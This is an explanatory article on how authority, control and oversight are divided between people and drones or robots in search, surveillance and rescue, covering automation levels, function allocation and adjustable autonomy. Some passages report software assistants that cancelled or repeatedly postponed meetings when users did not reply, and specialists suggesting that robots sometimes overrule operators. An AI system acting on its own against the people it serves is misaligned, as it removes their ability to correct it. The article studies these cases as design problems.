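# Dividing authority, roles and oversight between people and autonomous systems in search, surveillance and rescue

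## The missions, the machines and the decisions to be divided

Search and rescue means finding people who are lost, trapped or in danger and bringing them to safety. Surveillance is the slower job of watching a coast, a border or an industrial site for something that may happen there. Fire services, navies and volunteers now do part of this work with uncrewed drones, ground robots and boats. People steer some of these machines remotely, while others plan their own routes and pick out possible people in their camera images. Either way, a mission involves a series of decisions, and somebody has to settle which ones the machine may make alone, which must wait for a person, and who that person is.

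Huse (2026), in *Disse bruker drone til å finne deg*, reports that volunteers now fly drones in nearly every search and rescue operation in Norway, using infrared cameras to look for missing people. The Norwegian Red Cross joined almost 1,500 searches with drones in 2025.

### One missing hiker

In July 2026, an 83-year-old man became separated from his companion while hiking in remote country near Grand Canyon National Park. Helicopters and drones searched for him, but a ping from his mobile phone led rescuers to him nearly two days after he went missing. He was cold and unable to walk, and about 20 rescuers carried him out (ABC7 Los Angeles, *Hiker, 83, found safe after going missing near Grand Canyon National Park*, 2026).

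In an invented example, a hiker of the same age is overdue at dusk in similar country. His companion's call reaches an incident commander, the person in charge of the whole emergency response, including people and machines. The commander has a last known position, a guess at the man's pace, and perhaps a phone record, which software can turn into a map of likely places. A drone can't search the north and south canyons at the same time, so somebody has to decide where to search first.

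The choice of machine depends on the terrain, the task and often the time available. Flying drones cover open ground quickly but soon run down their batteries. Wheeled and tracked robots last longer and carry more, but they are little use on a cliff path. *Trial by Fire* (Murphy, 2004) describes a moment in the 2001 search of the World Trade Center ruins when a crane opened up a network of tunnels and the searchers had 20 minutes before the cranes started work again. A rescuer could have crawled in, but getting the permits for a safe entry would have taken longer than that, so the searchers sent the robot that was more than three times as fast as the others.

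An hour into the flight, the hiker's searchers see a warm patch beside a boulder on the infrared picture. It could be a man, a deer, or a rock that has kept the day's heat. People are not reliably good at this. In one hollow at the World Trade Center a robot's camera showed three sets of human remains, and numerous members of the search teams watched the pictures repeatedly and identified only one. Firefighters in Florida noticed the others later, on tape. (Murphy, writing in 2004, thought that computer vision was much worse still.)

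One decision is whether the drone should leave its search pattern to look more closely at the patch, which might be a man. Doing so uses a few minutes of battery and leaves a strip of ground unsearched for now, but the operator can easily undo it. Sending rescuers is a more serious decision because it puts a party on steep ground at night and makes them unavailable elsewhere.

Last, somebody has to decide when to stop. If the man is in an ambulance this is easy. If the drone has found nothing it is hard, because an empty search does not prove that he isn't there. Suppose the commander puts the chance that he is in the north canyon at 60 percent, and believes that one pass of the drone would show him 80 percent of the time if he were. After one empty pass, the chance that he is there after all is the chance that he was there and the drone missed him, divided by the total chance of an empty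 pass:

(0.6 × 0.2) / (1 − 0.6 × 0.8) ≈ 0.23

At 23 percent, it makes sense to search elsewhere without ruling out the canyon. But if the camera, at that height and over that scrub, would show him only 40 percent of the time, the same empty pass leaves a 47 percent chance that he is in the canyon, and moving on may be a bad mistake. The decision to stop therefore depends on a detection rate that perhaps nobody at the scene knows very well.

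### Watching and carrying

Surveillance involves many of the same decisions in very different proportions. A search party knows that there is somebody to find, but a watch may go on for weeks with nothing to find. Task Force 59, a US Navy unit in Bahrain, watches the waters of the Middle East with uncrewed boats and aircraft, partly because the Navy has too few crewed ships to do it. ABC News' *Unmanned drone boat rescues 2 US crew members after helicopter downed* (2026) explains that the unit uses AI to analyse patterns of behaviour in the sensor data and shares the results with commanders and ships in the region. The maker of one of its boats says that the boat can loiter at sea by itself for more than 50 days. Nobody can watch a screen for that long, so the machine does most of the looking and the person judges only the occasional alert. If real events are rare enough, most of those alerts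 will be false alarms.

Rescue differs from search and surveillance because it involves touching people. A drone can fly back over a warm patch it has passed, but a machine that lifts an injured person badly can do harm that a second attempt won't undo. Machines do carry casualties where the alternative is worse. Stars and Stripes (2026) reports that Ukrainian forces, under constant watch by Russian drones, evacuate wounded soldiers in armoured robotic vehicles, some of which have survived mine blasts and drone attacks on the way. The US Army has so far only strapped a test dummy to a drone in an exercise.

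According to the same article, a robot is of little use to a badly hurt person if no medic is there, and some rescues need troops to secure the ground first. When a US fighter jet went down over Iran earlier in 2026, the military sent dozens of aircraft and hundreds of people to recover its two crew members. A drone may well find the invented hiker, but if he can't walk, it will still take a group of people to get him out.

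### Who decides, who steers and who answers

A mission plan has to distinguish between authority, responsibility, control and oversight, which people confuse in everyday speech. Authority is the right to make a given decision or take a given action in the mission. Responsibility means being answerable for the outcome, whether or not one made the decision. Control, in the narrow sense, means determining what the machine does at a given moment, with a joystick or by command. Oversight means monitoring a system with the ability to correct, redirect or stop it, so someone who can watch a video feed but cannot intervene does not have oversight. The operator is the person who directs or supervises one or more robots during the mission, and may have only some of these.

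Kleiner's *Why The Future Of Disaster Relief Will Rely On Robots* describes an accident in Australia, where researchers at CSIRO, the national science agency, were working with a team of robots that explore underground spaces. One robot, with a small drone on its back, would not enter a corridor, although unexplored ground lay beyond it. The operator took over and steered it in. The corridor was too steep for the robot, which flipped over backwards and crushed the drone.

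Until the takeover, the robot's software had control, while the operator had oversight and the authority to override. The operator used that authority and from then on had control as well. Nobody exceeded their authority. The trouble was that the operator had the right to decide but lacked the information about the slope, which was in the robot's data and which taking the joystick did not provide. If this had happened in a real collapsed building, the incident commander would have had to answer for the lost machines without having steered anything.

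CSIRO responded by changing the operator's role. Its new control system let the operator mark an area of the map as high priority, and the robots worked out how to get there. This is directed autonomy, in which a person sets tasks or priority areas and the robot plans and moves by itself. The joystick arrangement is teleoperation, in which a person drives or flies a robot directly from a distance. Directed autonomy would have kept that robot out of that corridor, but it also gives operators less direct control when they see a danger that the robot's sensors miss.

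Two other phrases describe whether the machine waits for a person's approval. With a human in the loop, the system waits for approval before it acts. With a human on the loop, it acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. Suppose the drone over the canyon is flying its own search pattern when its software flags the warm patch. If the operator is in the loop, the drone requests approval to divert and continues its pattern, or hovers, until the operator answers. If the operator is on the loop, the drone turns towards the patch at once and the operator can call it back. A single mission can use both arrangements, and probably should. The drone may divert without approval, because that is easy to undo, but no rescuers leave the road until a person has looked at the picture. Researchers have also developed finer scales, called levels of automation.

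Keeping a human in the loop or on the loop requires a working radio link, which is often unavailable in a canyon or a tunnel. Without one, a drone that needs approval to act is left waiting, and a drone that may act without approval does so unsupervised. Mission planners therefore have to decide in advance what the drone may do while it is out of contact.

"Autonomous" is hard to define. Lyons, Sycara and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Autonomy Teaming*, use "automation" for technology that does a well-defined job within limits set by its designer or operator, and "autonomy" for technology that has some authority to direct its own actions and some ability to handle situations it wasn't designed for. They concede that the distinction is subjective. Their more useful point for a rescue team is that automating a task rarely removes the person. The person who did the task now supervises it, and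 decades of research have found that monitoring the technology often makes that person's work more complicated.

### From the World Trade Center to the Strait of Hormuz

The first known use of robots in urban search and rescue began within hours of the attack on the World Trade Center on 11 September 2001. Murphy led one of the teams. Most of the robots used in the rubble were shoebox-sized tracked vehicles on a cable. They could go 5 to 20 metres into the pile, compared with about 2 metres for a camera on a pole. They could also enter gaps too small or too hot for a person or a dog.

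Operators drove every robot on the pile by hand. Murphy explains that the rubble was more complex than anyone had expected, the sensors were poor, and rescue workers did not trust full autonomy. The robots also had no interface through which a computer could control them. Driving a tethered robot took two people, because one had to tend the cable, handling it more than twice a minute. The only wireless robot on the pile lost its radio link seven minutes into its run, and the team never got it back.

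A sector chief or the leader of a federal task force, not the robot operators, chose which void to search, and the task forces had the main say in which robot to send. Between 11 and 21 September, the task forces called the robots out eight times and used them on four of those occasions, for an average of under seven minutes in each void. The robots found remains but no survivors. Murphy suspects that the teams underused them, though the numbers were low mainly because there were few chances to search.

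Progress in the field was slow after that. Drew (2021), in *Multi-Agent Systems for Search and Rescue Applications*, counted at least 40 documented disaster responses with robots since 2001. Only four involved three or more robots at once, and only two of those, both with marine robots, involved any autonomy. Drew expected people to stay in the loop for the foreseeable future because mistakes in tasks such as identifying a victim have such serious consequences.

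Competitions advanced faster than real rescue work. From 2017 the US defence research agency DARPA funded a challenge in which teams of robots had to map and search underground spaces where radio signals fade. Kleiner reports that the best teams let their robots explore out of contact for a certain time and then return to radio range to report. Kostas Alexis, whose team won, describes a single person giving the robots a few high-level commands. This directed autonomy worked under hard conditions, but not for very long, as most teams had only one or two robots still running after an hour. In real emergencies, rescuers kept to simpler arrangements. When a parking garage collapsed in Manhattan in April 2023, they sent in flying drones and a doglike walking robot, which fell over on the rubble, to look for survivors and check whether people could safely go back in.

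In June 2026, a US Army Apache helicopter went down off Oman, near the Strait of Hormuz. Task Force 59 sent a Corsair, a 24-foot uncrewed boat made by the Texas company Saronic. The two aviators climbed aboard, and the boat took them to another place on the water, where a helicopter hoisted them up. Central Command, which runs US forces in the region, said the rescue took about two hours. It was believed to be the first known US recovery of people at sea by an uncrewed military vessel, according to Reuters in ARY News' *What is the sea drone that rescued US helicopter crew?* (2026).

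In the terms above, this was a teleoperated rescue. Military officials told US media that an operator piloted the boat remotely, according to the Agence France-Presse report in Space War's *Drone rescue highlights US Navy's autonomous push*. Much of the coverage nevertheless suggested that the boat had acted alone. DefenseScoop's *Autonomous Corsair maritime drone rescues US military pilots after crash near Oman* (2026) calls the boat autonomous in its headline. An AI-generated summary in the OECD's public monitor of AI incidents, *AI-Enabled Drone Boat Rescues Downed US Pilots Near Oman* (2026), goes further and says the boat "autonomously" located and rescued the pilots.

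The mistake is easy to make because the boat can do a good deal by itself. Saronic says that a Corsair can carry out a mission with minimal human interaction and can identify and follow targets on its own, with people in the loop over a data link, according to TWZ's *This Is The Corsair Drone Boat That Plucked The Downed Apache Crew*. But a product sheet only describes what the boat can do, not how people used it on a given night.

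People made most of the other decisions as well. Captain Tim Hawkins, the Central Command spokesman, said that the boat was chosen for its proximity and capability, according to MarineLink's *US Navy Drone Rescues Apache Helicopter Crew* (2026). Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, told Agence France-Presse that the Navy uses these boats for surveillance and that they "aren't necessarily equipped for search and rescue". It helped a great deal that both aviators could climb in by themselves, since an unconscious one could not have and there was no medic on board.

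Hawkins's published statements don't establish whether a person or the boat's software first spotted the two people in the water. TWZ guesses that the boat's automatic detection would have helped, and DefenseScoop guesses that the boat's sensors probably did. Recognising the two people is the only decision in this rescue that software may have made.

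## Splitting a mission into functions and setting the machine's share of each

A rescue such as the Corsair's consists of several jobs, so "autonomous" is a poor description of the whole. Engineers get further with function allocation. They break a mission into functions, which are pieces of work with a definite result, such as finding warm objects in an infrared picture. For each function, they decide whether a person or a machine does it, or how the two share it. Then they check whether anyone could do the work left to the person, and start again if not.

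### Lists of strengths

Fitts, Henneman and colleagues (1951), in *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System*, made the best-known early attempt to divide functions between people and machines. They were ten psychologists advising the US board that planned air navigation, and wanted to forecast what people would do in a future control system. They judged that people were better than the machines of the day at detecting very faint light or sound, perceiving patterns, improvising, remembering a great deal for years and recalling the relevant part, reasoning from cases to a general rule, and exercising judgement. They judged machines better at reacting fast and applying force smoothly, doing routine work, storing information briefly and then erasing it completely, reasoning from given premises (including computation), and doing many things at once.

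A planner who takes the list literally gives each function to whichever side is better at it. In the search for the missing hiker, this works well for the easy cases. The drone flies back and forth over the canyon at a constant height because that is routine, and the commander decides how far to trust the companion's account because that takes judgement. It is harder to decide who should spot the warm patch beside the boulder. The 1951 list gives perceiving patterns as a human strength, yet searchers at the World Trade Center overlooked human remains on their screens.

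Fitts and his co-authors expected the list to become outdated, since "we cannot foresee what machines can be built to do". By 1962 Fitts had lost confidence in it and called it "trivial and somewhat misleading". Sixty years after the list appeared, de Winter and Dodou (2011), in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*, named face recognition and lip-reading as jobs that computers did better in some circumstances. They still defended the list because it captures the main pattern in automation, that people automate what machines do better. They also expected the person to keep the bigger picture in view, partly because the artificial intelligence promised in the 1960s had not arrived, a reason that is much weaker in 2026.

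A more damaging criticism, which de Winter and Dodou report from Dekker and Woods, is that handing a job to a machine changes the jobs that remain. This would be true even if every entry were correct. If software takes over watching the infrared picture, for example, the operator no longer sees the ground go by and loses the feel for how thick the scrub is. The commander needs to know that to decide whether to leave the canyon after a pass that finds nothing.

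Researchers have since turned the comparison of strengths into a calculation. Ali, Azevedo-Sa and colleagues (2022), in *Heterogeneous human–robot task allocation based on artificial trust*, have a robot estimate how likely each team member is to succeed at a task. For each ability, the robot holds a lower bound ℓ and an upper bound u on how good the member is, on a scale from 0 to 1. If the task requires a level r between those bounds, the estimated chance of success is

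(u − r) / (u − ℓ)

The estimate is 1 below the lower bound and 0 above the upper bound. If the task needs several abilities, the robot multiplies the estimates. It then gives the task to the member with the highest expected reward, which is the chance of success times the value of success, minus the cost of using that member.

Suppose that identifying the warm patch requires an ability level of 0.6. The robot estimates the software's ability at between 0.4 and 0.8, which gives a 0.5 chance of success, and the operator's at between 0.5 and 0.9, which gives 0.75. Using the software deducts 10 points from the expected score, and using the operator's time deducts 40. If a correct identification is worth 100 points, the software scores higher, by 40 to 35. If it is worth 200, the operator scores higher, by 110 to 90. The same function can therefore go to the machine early in the search and to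 a person later, when the man has less time left and a correct identification is worth more.

In simulations of one person and one robot, this method earned more total reward than random allocation or one earlier method. The robot also adjusts its bounds after each success or failure, so it can start without prior information about its teammate. But Ali and colleagues assume that each task is assigned entirely to one team member and does not depend on any other task.

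### Ten levels of sharing

A person and a machine can also share a single decision. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, proposed a scale for this. They were writing about undersea vehicles that people control from a distance, including vehicles for underwater search and for recovering objects. The scale is best known in the version that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, printed, which runs roughly as follows:

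1. The machine offers no help, and the person decides and does everything.
2. The machine offers a full set of options.
3. It narrows the options to a few.
4. It suggests one.
5. It carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
6. It gives the person a limited time to veto the action, then acts.
7. It acts, and then always informs the person.
8. It acts, and informs the person only on request.
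9. It acts, and informs the person only if it decides to.
10. It decides everything and acts, ignoring the person.

A human in the loop corresponds to level 5, and a human on the loop to levels 6 and 7. If the drone's query about the warm patch gets no reply, the drone stays on its pattern at level 5, but at level 6 it diverts once the time runs out. In a canyon, a missing reply is more likely to result from a lost radio link than from a decision to allow the diversion, so level 6 is unsuitable for any action that would be bad if nobody had seen the query. From level 8 upwards, human oversight is doubtful, because the operator can't call the drone back from a diversion that hasn't been reported.

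### A level for each stage of the work

A single autonomy level for a whole drone leaves out most of what a team needs to know, because the same drone may fly by itself, be poor at recognising people and have no authority over where rescuers go. Parasuraman and colleagues therefore set a separate level for each of four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. The table applies this to the hiker. The settings are one reasonable choice for the invented case, and two of the stages have two rows because they contain both a low-stakes decision and a high-stakes one.

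| Stage | In the hiker search | Level | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | The drone flies the search pattern and records infrared video | 7 | The work is routine, and the operator can see the track and correct it |
| Analysing it | Software marks warm patches and suggests what each one is; the operator sees the whole picture | 4 | Software doesn't tire, but overlooking the man is the worst error, and the operator may catch it |
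| Choosing an action | The drone leaves its pattern for a closer look | 6 | A wrong choice costs a few minutes of battery, even if the radio link is down |
| Choosing an action | The commander sends a party; software ranks the likeliest patches | 3 | A wrong choice puts rescuers at risk and is hard to undo |
| Carrying it out | The drone flies to the patch | 7 | The operator can call it back |
| Carrying it out | Rescuers climb to the man and bring him out | 1 | The team has no machine that can do it |

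The ten levels describe decisions, so they fit the first two stages only loosely. For those stages, it is enough to rate automation as higher or lower.

Parasuraman and colleagues also proposed that the designer check such a table first for how the settings affect the person's performance, and then for matters such as the machine's reliability and the consequences of a wrong action. If diversions are set at level 6 and the drone finds a hillside of sun-warmed rocks, the operator gets a veto request every 20 seconds and has no time to study the patches, which was the reason for keeping the analysis at level 4. The designer might raise diversions to level 7, or limit how many the drone can make in an hour. Teams can also change levels during a mission, which is called adjustable autonomy.

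### The objection from work that people and machines do jointly

As that example shows, a change in one row of the table can spoil another, even though the rows look independent. If the software leaves a patch unmarked and the operator overlooks it too, the commander never gets to choose whether to send a party there, whatever level the table gives that choice. The analysis also depends on the flying, because an operator who can't tell whether an image shows a man or a deer may need the drone to circle lower.

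In *Coactive Design* (2014), Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues base their alternative on dependencies like these. A dependency is hard if the work cannot go on without it, for example when a robot cannot lift a beam alone. It is soft if it only offers a chance to do better, for example when an operator notices fog coming up the canyon and warns the rest of the team. Allocation deals mainly with hard dependencies. Johnson and colleagues suspect that handling soft ones well separates great teams from good ones, though this is only their observation so far.

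They ask whether people and machines can do three things for one another:

- **Observe.** Each party makes the relevant part of its own state, and of what it knows about the task and the surroundings, visible to the others.
- **Predict.** Each acts regularly enough that the others can plan around it.
- **Direct.** Each can influence what the others do, by a command or just by a timely warning.

In the CSIRO robot accident, for example, the operator could direct the robot but had not observed the slope, so could not predict the fall.

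To apply the test, a designer lists the subtasks and what each one requires, names a possible performer and possible supporters, and rates each of them with a colour. For the performer, green means that it can do the subtask alone, yellow that it is not fully reliable, orange that it has some of the ability but not enough, and red that it has none. For a supporter, green means that its help would make the work more efficient, yellow that its help would make the result more reliable, orange that the performer needs its help, and red that it cannot help.

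For the warm patch, the software is a yellow performer and the operator a yellow supporter. To give that support, the operator must see the picture around the patch as well as the software's label, and know when the drone will ask for help. An answer of "deer" must also change where the drone flies next. Johnson and colleagues take a similar case from Fong, whose robot sent a picture of an obstacle to a handheld computer when it was unsure whether it could drive through. If the person didn't answer yes or no in time, the robot decided for itself.

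Johnson's team tried the method in a 2013 DARPA competition in which teams remotely operated a simulated humanoid robot. The robot had to cross mud and debris, drive a car, and connect a fire hose to a tap and turn the valve. Every command was delayed by at least half a second. Of the 26 teams that qualified, Johnson's won with 52 of 60 possible points, and the runners-up scored 39.

For the hose task, the team first recorded a successful grasp as a fixed sequence of movements and had the robot replay it. This failed repeatedly because the robot could not check its own grip and the automation no longer let the operator check it. The team then let the operator step through the sequence and preview each movement, but this was still not enough because the operator could only abort a bad movement. Finally, the team let the operator change, repeat or skip any step. Over five competition runs,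 the robot used 50 such sequences, half of which ran without intervention. Eight failed, and the operator recovered from all of them.

An allocation table would have shown little of this, because the machine performs "Grasp the hose" in all three versions. The improvement came from what the operator could see and change. The competition is weaker evidence for the method as a whole. It did not compare coactive design with function allocation, the teams differed in many other ways (Johnson's team put a large effort into a reliable walking program), and the people who devised the method also reported its success. The teams also faced no rubble, smoke or casualties.

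### What levels are still good for

Coactive design and function allocation are closer than the argument between them suggests. Both begin by breaking the task into subtasks and naming who could perform each one. They differ in what comes next, where function allocation, the older approach, has one clear advantage in that it answers whether to automate a given function. De Winter and Dodou complain that theories of human and machine as partners give no explicit answer to this question and are hard to prove wrong. They cite Lintern, who thinks that anyone who wants to work with engineers cannot give up on the question.

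Levels of automation let a buyer write requirements that an inspector can check. For example, a contract can state that a drone must not divert at an automation level above 5 when it has no radio link. Requiring the drone to "be a good teammate" would not help the buyer or the inspector. The FAA's *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US aviation regulator's design standard, includes a table of levels from high to low for this sort of work. Levels also make it possible to compare two search drones whose makers both call them autonomous.

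Levels of automation are less useful for predicting how people will behave. Jamieson and Skraaning largely agree with a critical review by Kaber, who argues that existing models of types and levels may not describe what operators of complex systems do, so that predictions and observations disagree. All three want research to move from laboratory tasks to the problems of real operating environments. It therefore seems sensible to use levels to record what the machine may do, but to distrust performance forecasts based on the level alone. Checking what each party can observe, predict and direct then shows whether people can do the jobs that the levels leave them.

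### Answering for a decision that the machine makes

At level 7 the machine has the authority to act, but people remain responsible for what it does. If a team lets software dismiss warm patches by itself, and the software dismisses the hiker as a rock, the operator and the commander will have to answer for that. *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance* (2014) warns that turning an active controller into a passive monitor can be a poor design choice, especially when society still holds that person responsible for the outcome.

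Monitoring the machine's decisions can take a lot of work. Suppose that in one night the software examines 600 warm patches and dismisses 570. If an operator wants to be able to answer for every dismissal and needs 15 seconds to check each one, the checks will take nearly two and a half hours. Checking one in ten takes about 14 minutes but leaves 513 dismissed patches that no person has seen. The allocation in the table above avoids this problem by keeping the analysis at level 4, but the operator then has to watch the whole picture.

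Fitts and colleagues suggested in 1951 that monitoring was one of the worst kinds of work for keeping a person alert, and that somebody who has to take over in an emergency needs to understand the situation at that moment and for a short time before it. They presented the claim that people monitor automatic equipment badly as a hypothesis for testing, and the chairman of the committee that had commissioned them expected disagreement. Fitts and colleagues proposed having machines monitor people instead, as railways had long used automatic equipment to guard against collisions while people kept the traffic moving. In the hiker search, software could refuse to send two drones into the same canyon at the same height, or warn the commander that no drone has covered a strip of ground.

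Another of their principles makes the mismatch worse. They held that, other things being equal, the best-informed person should decide, close to where the information arises, and by this they meant pilots and ground controllers. If a team extends the rule to machines, each improvement to the drone's sensors becomes a reason to give the drone more authority, while the person accountable for the result stays at the roadside with a poorer view.

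### What designers now write down about authority

An allocation of functions binds a system's builders only if somebody writes it into the requirements, the statements of what the system must do. In *A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements*, Mavridou, Taylor and colleagues (2026) sorted 361 requirements for teams of people and robots, taken from 14 standards, reports and papers, into six categories and 21 subcategories. They then tested the scheme on 448 requirements from 19 other sources. Of these, 412 fitted an existing subcategory, and the other 36 fitted a category but none of its subcategories.

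Communication and decision support is the largest category, with 100 of the first 361 requirements. Control and coordination, which covers who sets the machine's share of the work and who does what, has 59. One typical requirement is that the system indicate whether it or the operator should perform an operation at a given time. "Team capabilities and authority" has 76, but 64 of these concern what the system can do and 12 concern constraints on the people. Requirements for overriding the machine or shutting it down come under safety.

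The table gives the counts for the subcategories most directly related to authority. The last column covers the part of the test set from four sources on emergency and first response.

| Subject of the requirement | First set (361) | Test set (448) | Emergency response (61) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range of control, including levels of automation | 23 | 19 | 1 |
| Changing the system's settings | 14 | 15 | 1 |
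| Who is responsible for which operation | 13 | 16 | 4 |
| Overriding or shutting down the machine | 11 | 4 | 0 |
| Coordinating several people or machines | 5 | 8 | 3 |
| Authorising a start or restart | 4 | 3 | 0 |

Levels are still the most common way to describe authority, despite criticism. Mavridou and colleagues treat levels 1 to 4 as led by the human, 5 and 6 as shared, and 7 to 10 as led by the robot. When something fails, they divide the work much as the four-stage model would. The robot detects the fault and makes itself safe, the person usually chooses the response, and both carry it out.

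Few of the requirements cover what should happen when something goes wrong. In the test set, only one of 448 requirements dealt with recovering from a failure, and none required a decision aid to warn of a problem it could not handle. Mavridou and colleagues conclude that there is a genuine gap in what people specify. Their counts only partly support this, because a drone may need only one well-written requirement for a stop button. The counts also come from four sources, drawn partly from research papers, so they can't show what fire services demand when they buy equipment. Still, none of the 61 emergency requirements covered override or restart, which is striking because robots in collapsed buildings so often fall over and lose their radio links.

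Most of the requirements assume that the person controls the robot, but the five specialists interviewed for the paper described cases of error or time pressure in which the robot has to guide the person, or even temporarily overrule them. One example would be an operator steering a robot into a corridor that is too steep for it.

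## Passing control between person and machine during a mission

The levels in the hiker's table, set at dusk, may no longer work an hour later if the operator is on the radio to the commander or the drone has flown behind a ridge. The hard part of adjustable autonomy is deciding when to change the machine's share of the decisions, and what the machine should do if it hands a decision to someone who doesn't answer.

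### Asking, waiting and taking the decision back

*Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2011) describes the difficulty of passing decisions between people and software in an office. Members of a research group at the University of Southern California were given software assistants, called Friday, to move meetings and find speakers. The first version learned from its user's earlier choices when to decide and when to ask. If the user didn't answer, it waited indefinitely while the other people sat in the meeting room. The researchers then set a five-minute limit, after which Friday decided by itself. This ended the waiting, but one Friday wrongly cancelled the group's weekly meeting when its user didn't answer in time. Another Friday postponed a meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time.

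A fixed limit doesn't depend on how bad a wrong decision would be or how likely the person is to answer soon. Scerri and colleagues replaced it with a transfer-of-control strategy, a sequence of steps that the software plans in advance. The software can give the decision to a person for a limited time, take it back, or change the team's schedule to allow more time. The sequence ends as soon as the decision is made. In the hiker search, the drone might ask the operator about the warm patch, wait, send a second drone to search elsewhere in the meantime, ask again, and finally decide by itself.

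They compare strategies by expected utility, which is the average value of the decision minus the average cost of the delay. For the strategy "ask a person, wait until time T, then let the robot decide", it is

EU(T) = ∫₀ᵀ P(t) × [Qₚ(t) − W(t)] dt + S(T) × [Qᵣ(T) − W(T)]

- **P(t)** is the probability density of a reply at time t. With time in seconds, it is roughly the chance that the reply comes in that particular second.
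- **Qₚ(t)** is the expected quality of the person's decision at time t. It weighs each possible decision by its probability and by how good or bad its consequences would be.
- **Qᵣ(T)** is the same quantity for the robot, if it decides at time T.
- **W(t)** is the cost to the team of having had no decision until time t.
- **S(T)** is the chance that no reply has come by time T, which is the integral of P(t) from T onwards.

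The integral covers cases where the person answers in time, and the next term covers cases where the robot has to decide.

### Why 50 seconds is the right wait in one case

Suppose the first drone has to either drop down to the warm patch or move on, and the second drone hovers until it does one or the other. A decision by the operator is worth 1.0 on average and a decision by the drone's software 0.7. The operator's reply time follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 60 seconds, so the chance of a reply in the next second is always about 1 in 60, however long the drone has waited. A delay of t seconds subtracts 0.00005 × t² from the value of the decision, which is 0.005 after ten seconds, 0.18 after a minute and 0.72 after two.

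If the software decides at once, there is no delay and the expected utility is 0.70.

If the drone waits indefinitely, the operator always decides, which is worth 1.0 before accounting for delay. Delay reduces utility by an average of 0.00005 times the average of t². For an exponential distribution, the average of t² is twice the square of the mean, or 7,200, so the loss is 0.36 and the expected utility is 0.64. A reply that takes exactly the average time reduces utility by only 0.18. Occasional very long waits account for the rest of the loss, and they make asking a well-informed person worse than not asking at all.

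If the drone waits up to 50 seconds for a reply before deciding for itself, the chance that no reply arrives in that time is e^(−50/60), or 0.43. The average quality of the decision is therefore 0.57 × 1.0 + 0.43 × 0.7, or 0.87. The delay reduces utility by only 0.07 on average, because the limit prevents long waits. The expected utility is about 0.80, better than either of the simple policies.

No limit does better than 50 seconds in this example. Each extra second of waiting gives a 1 in 60 chance of gaining 0.3, an expected gain of 0.005. It also increases the loss from delay by 0.0001 × t, which reaches 0.005 at 50 seconds. After that, each second adds more loss than expected gain.

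The limit exists only because each second of delay adds a larger penalty than the one before. If every second added the same penalty, say 0.003, the comparison would come out the same way at every moment, and the drone should leave the question with the operator for as long as the operator needs. Scerri and colleagues prove a general version of this result, which counts against the intuition that a machine should always have a time-out.

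Gaining time can also help. Suppose that after 50 seconds the drone can send its companion to search another strip, which lowers utility by 0.05 but resets the clock for delay to zero. The drone can then wait up to another 50 seconds on the same terms. This raises the expected utility of the whole strategy from 0.80 to about 0.82, and it would be worth doing for any loss below about 0.10. It does little good if the operator almost never replies, or if the reply was about to come anyway. The loss usually grows with each repetition, as it did for the people whose meeting was moved 50 times.

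### When the reply rate is wrong

The 50-second limit depends on a guess about how fast the operator replies. The table shows results for different true average reply times, with everything else in the example unchanged. Negative values mean that the harm from the delay was greater than the benefit of a good decision.

| True average reply time | Decide at once | Wait 50 s, then decide | Wait indefinitely | Best limit and its value |
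|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 s | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 150 s, 0.96 |
| 60 s | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 50 s, 0.80 |
| 120 s | 0.70 | 0.71 | −0.44 | 25 s, 0.73 |
| 300 s | 0.70 | 0.63 | −8.00 | 10 s, 0.70 |
| No reply ever comes | 0.70 | 0.58 | Loss keeps growing | 0 s, 0.70 |

Overestimating the operator's speed does more harm than underestimating it. The 50-second limit loses almost nothing if the operator is three times as fast as the drone assumes, but if the operator takes five times as long as assumed, the drone would do better not to ask. Waiting indefinitely produces disastrous figures partly because the calculation assumes that the penalty for delay rises for ever. The model of Scerri and colleagues includes a deadline after which the penalty stops growing, which in a search might be when the battery runs out.

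Reply times do vary this much. Friday's users took five minutes on average to answer at their desks and an hour on a handheld device. The final version of the system therefore chose a strategy based on the user's location and the meeting's importance. From June to December 2000 it monitored nearly 700 meetings for ten users, and it never repeated the first version's blunders. This is encouraging, though the people who built the system were among its users, and a missed meeting is a minor failure. A rescue team would also have to put numbers on the quality of a decision and the harm from delay, which is harder in a cliff rescue than in scheduling a seminar.

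Even a team that won't attempt the numbers has to decide what the robot should do when nobody answers its request for help. *Human-Robot Interaction via a Joint-Initiative Supervised Autonomy (JISA) Framework* (Sidaoui, Daher and Asmar, 2021) requires the designer to make this choice for each kind of request. The robot requests help when a measure of its confidence drops below a threshold, or after an event such as the loss of sensor data. If nobody answers, it may keep waiting, ask again, treat the request as approved or refused after a set time, or put the request aside and do something else. For the warm patch, putting the request aside is probably best, since the drone can store the position and come back.

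A robot can only request help with problems it detects. If its laser scanner misses a pane of glass, for example, the robot will drive toward the glass without requesting help. Sidaoui and colleagues therefore also let the person step in without being asked.

### Controllers that switch modes by themselves

The reverse problem occurs when a person in difficulty doesn't hand over control. An operator steering a robot while giving a victim's position over the radio may not notice that the robot has stopped. Mixed initiative is a form of adjustable autonomy in which either the person or the machine may start a change of control. To do so, the machine needs a way to detect that things are going badly.

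Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin (2019), in *Mixed-Initiative variable autonomy for remotely operated mobile robots*, built such a controller for a wheeled robot with two modes, teleoperation by joypad and autonomous driving to a point on a map. While the robot drives, a planning program calculates how fast it should be moving towards its goal if there were no unexpected obstacles and no sensor noise. The controller subtracts the robot's actual speed from this ideal speed to get an error e, and smooths the result so that a brief hesitation doesn't count:

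new average = 0.06 × e + 0.94 × old average

In the first version, the controller switched modes whenever the average error passed 0.07 metres per second, whoever was driving. The largest error it could register was 0.1, so a robot that had been driving perfectly and then suddenly stopped would pass the threshold after 20 readings. The researchers had fitted both numbers to recordings of when people chose to switch in an earlier experiment, but the controller still switched far too often in a pilot test. Its replacement grades the error as small, medium or large, with overlapping boundaries, and switches only if the error is large and the robot is not reversing. A reversing robot is probably getting out of a corner, and whoever is driving should be left to finish.

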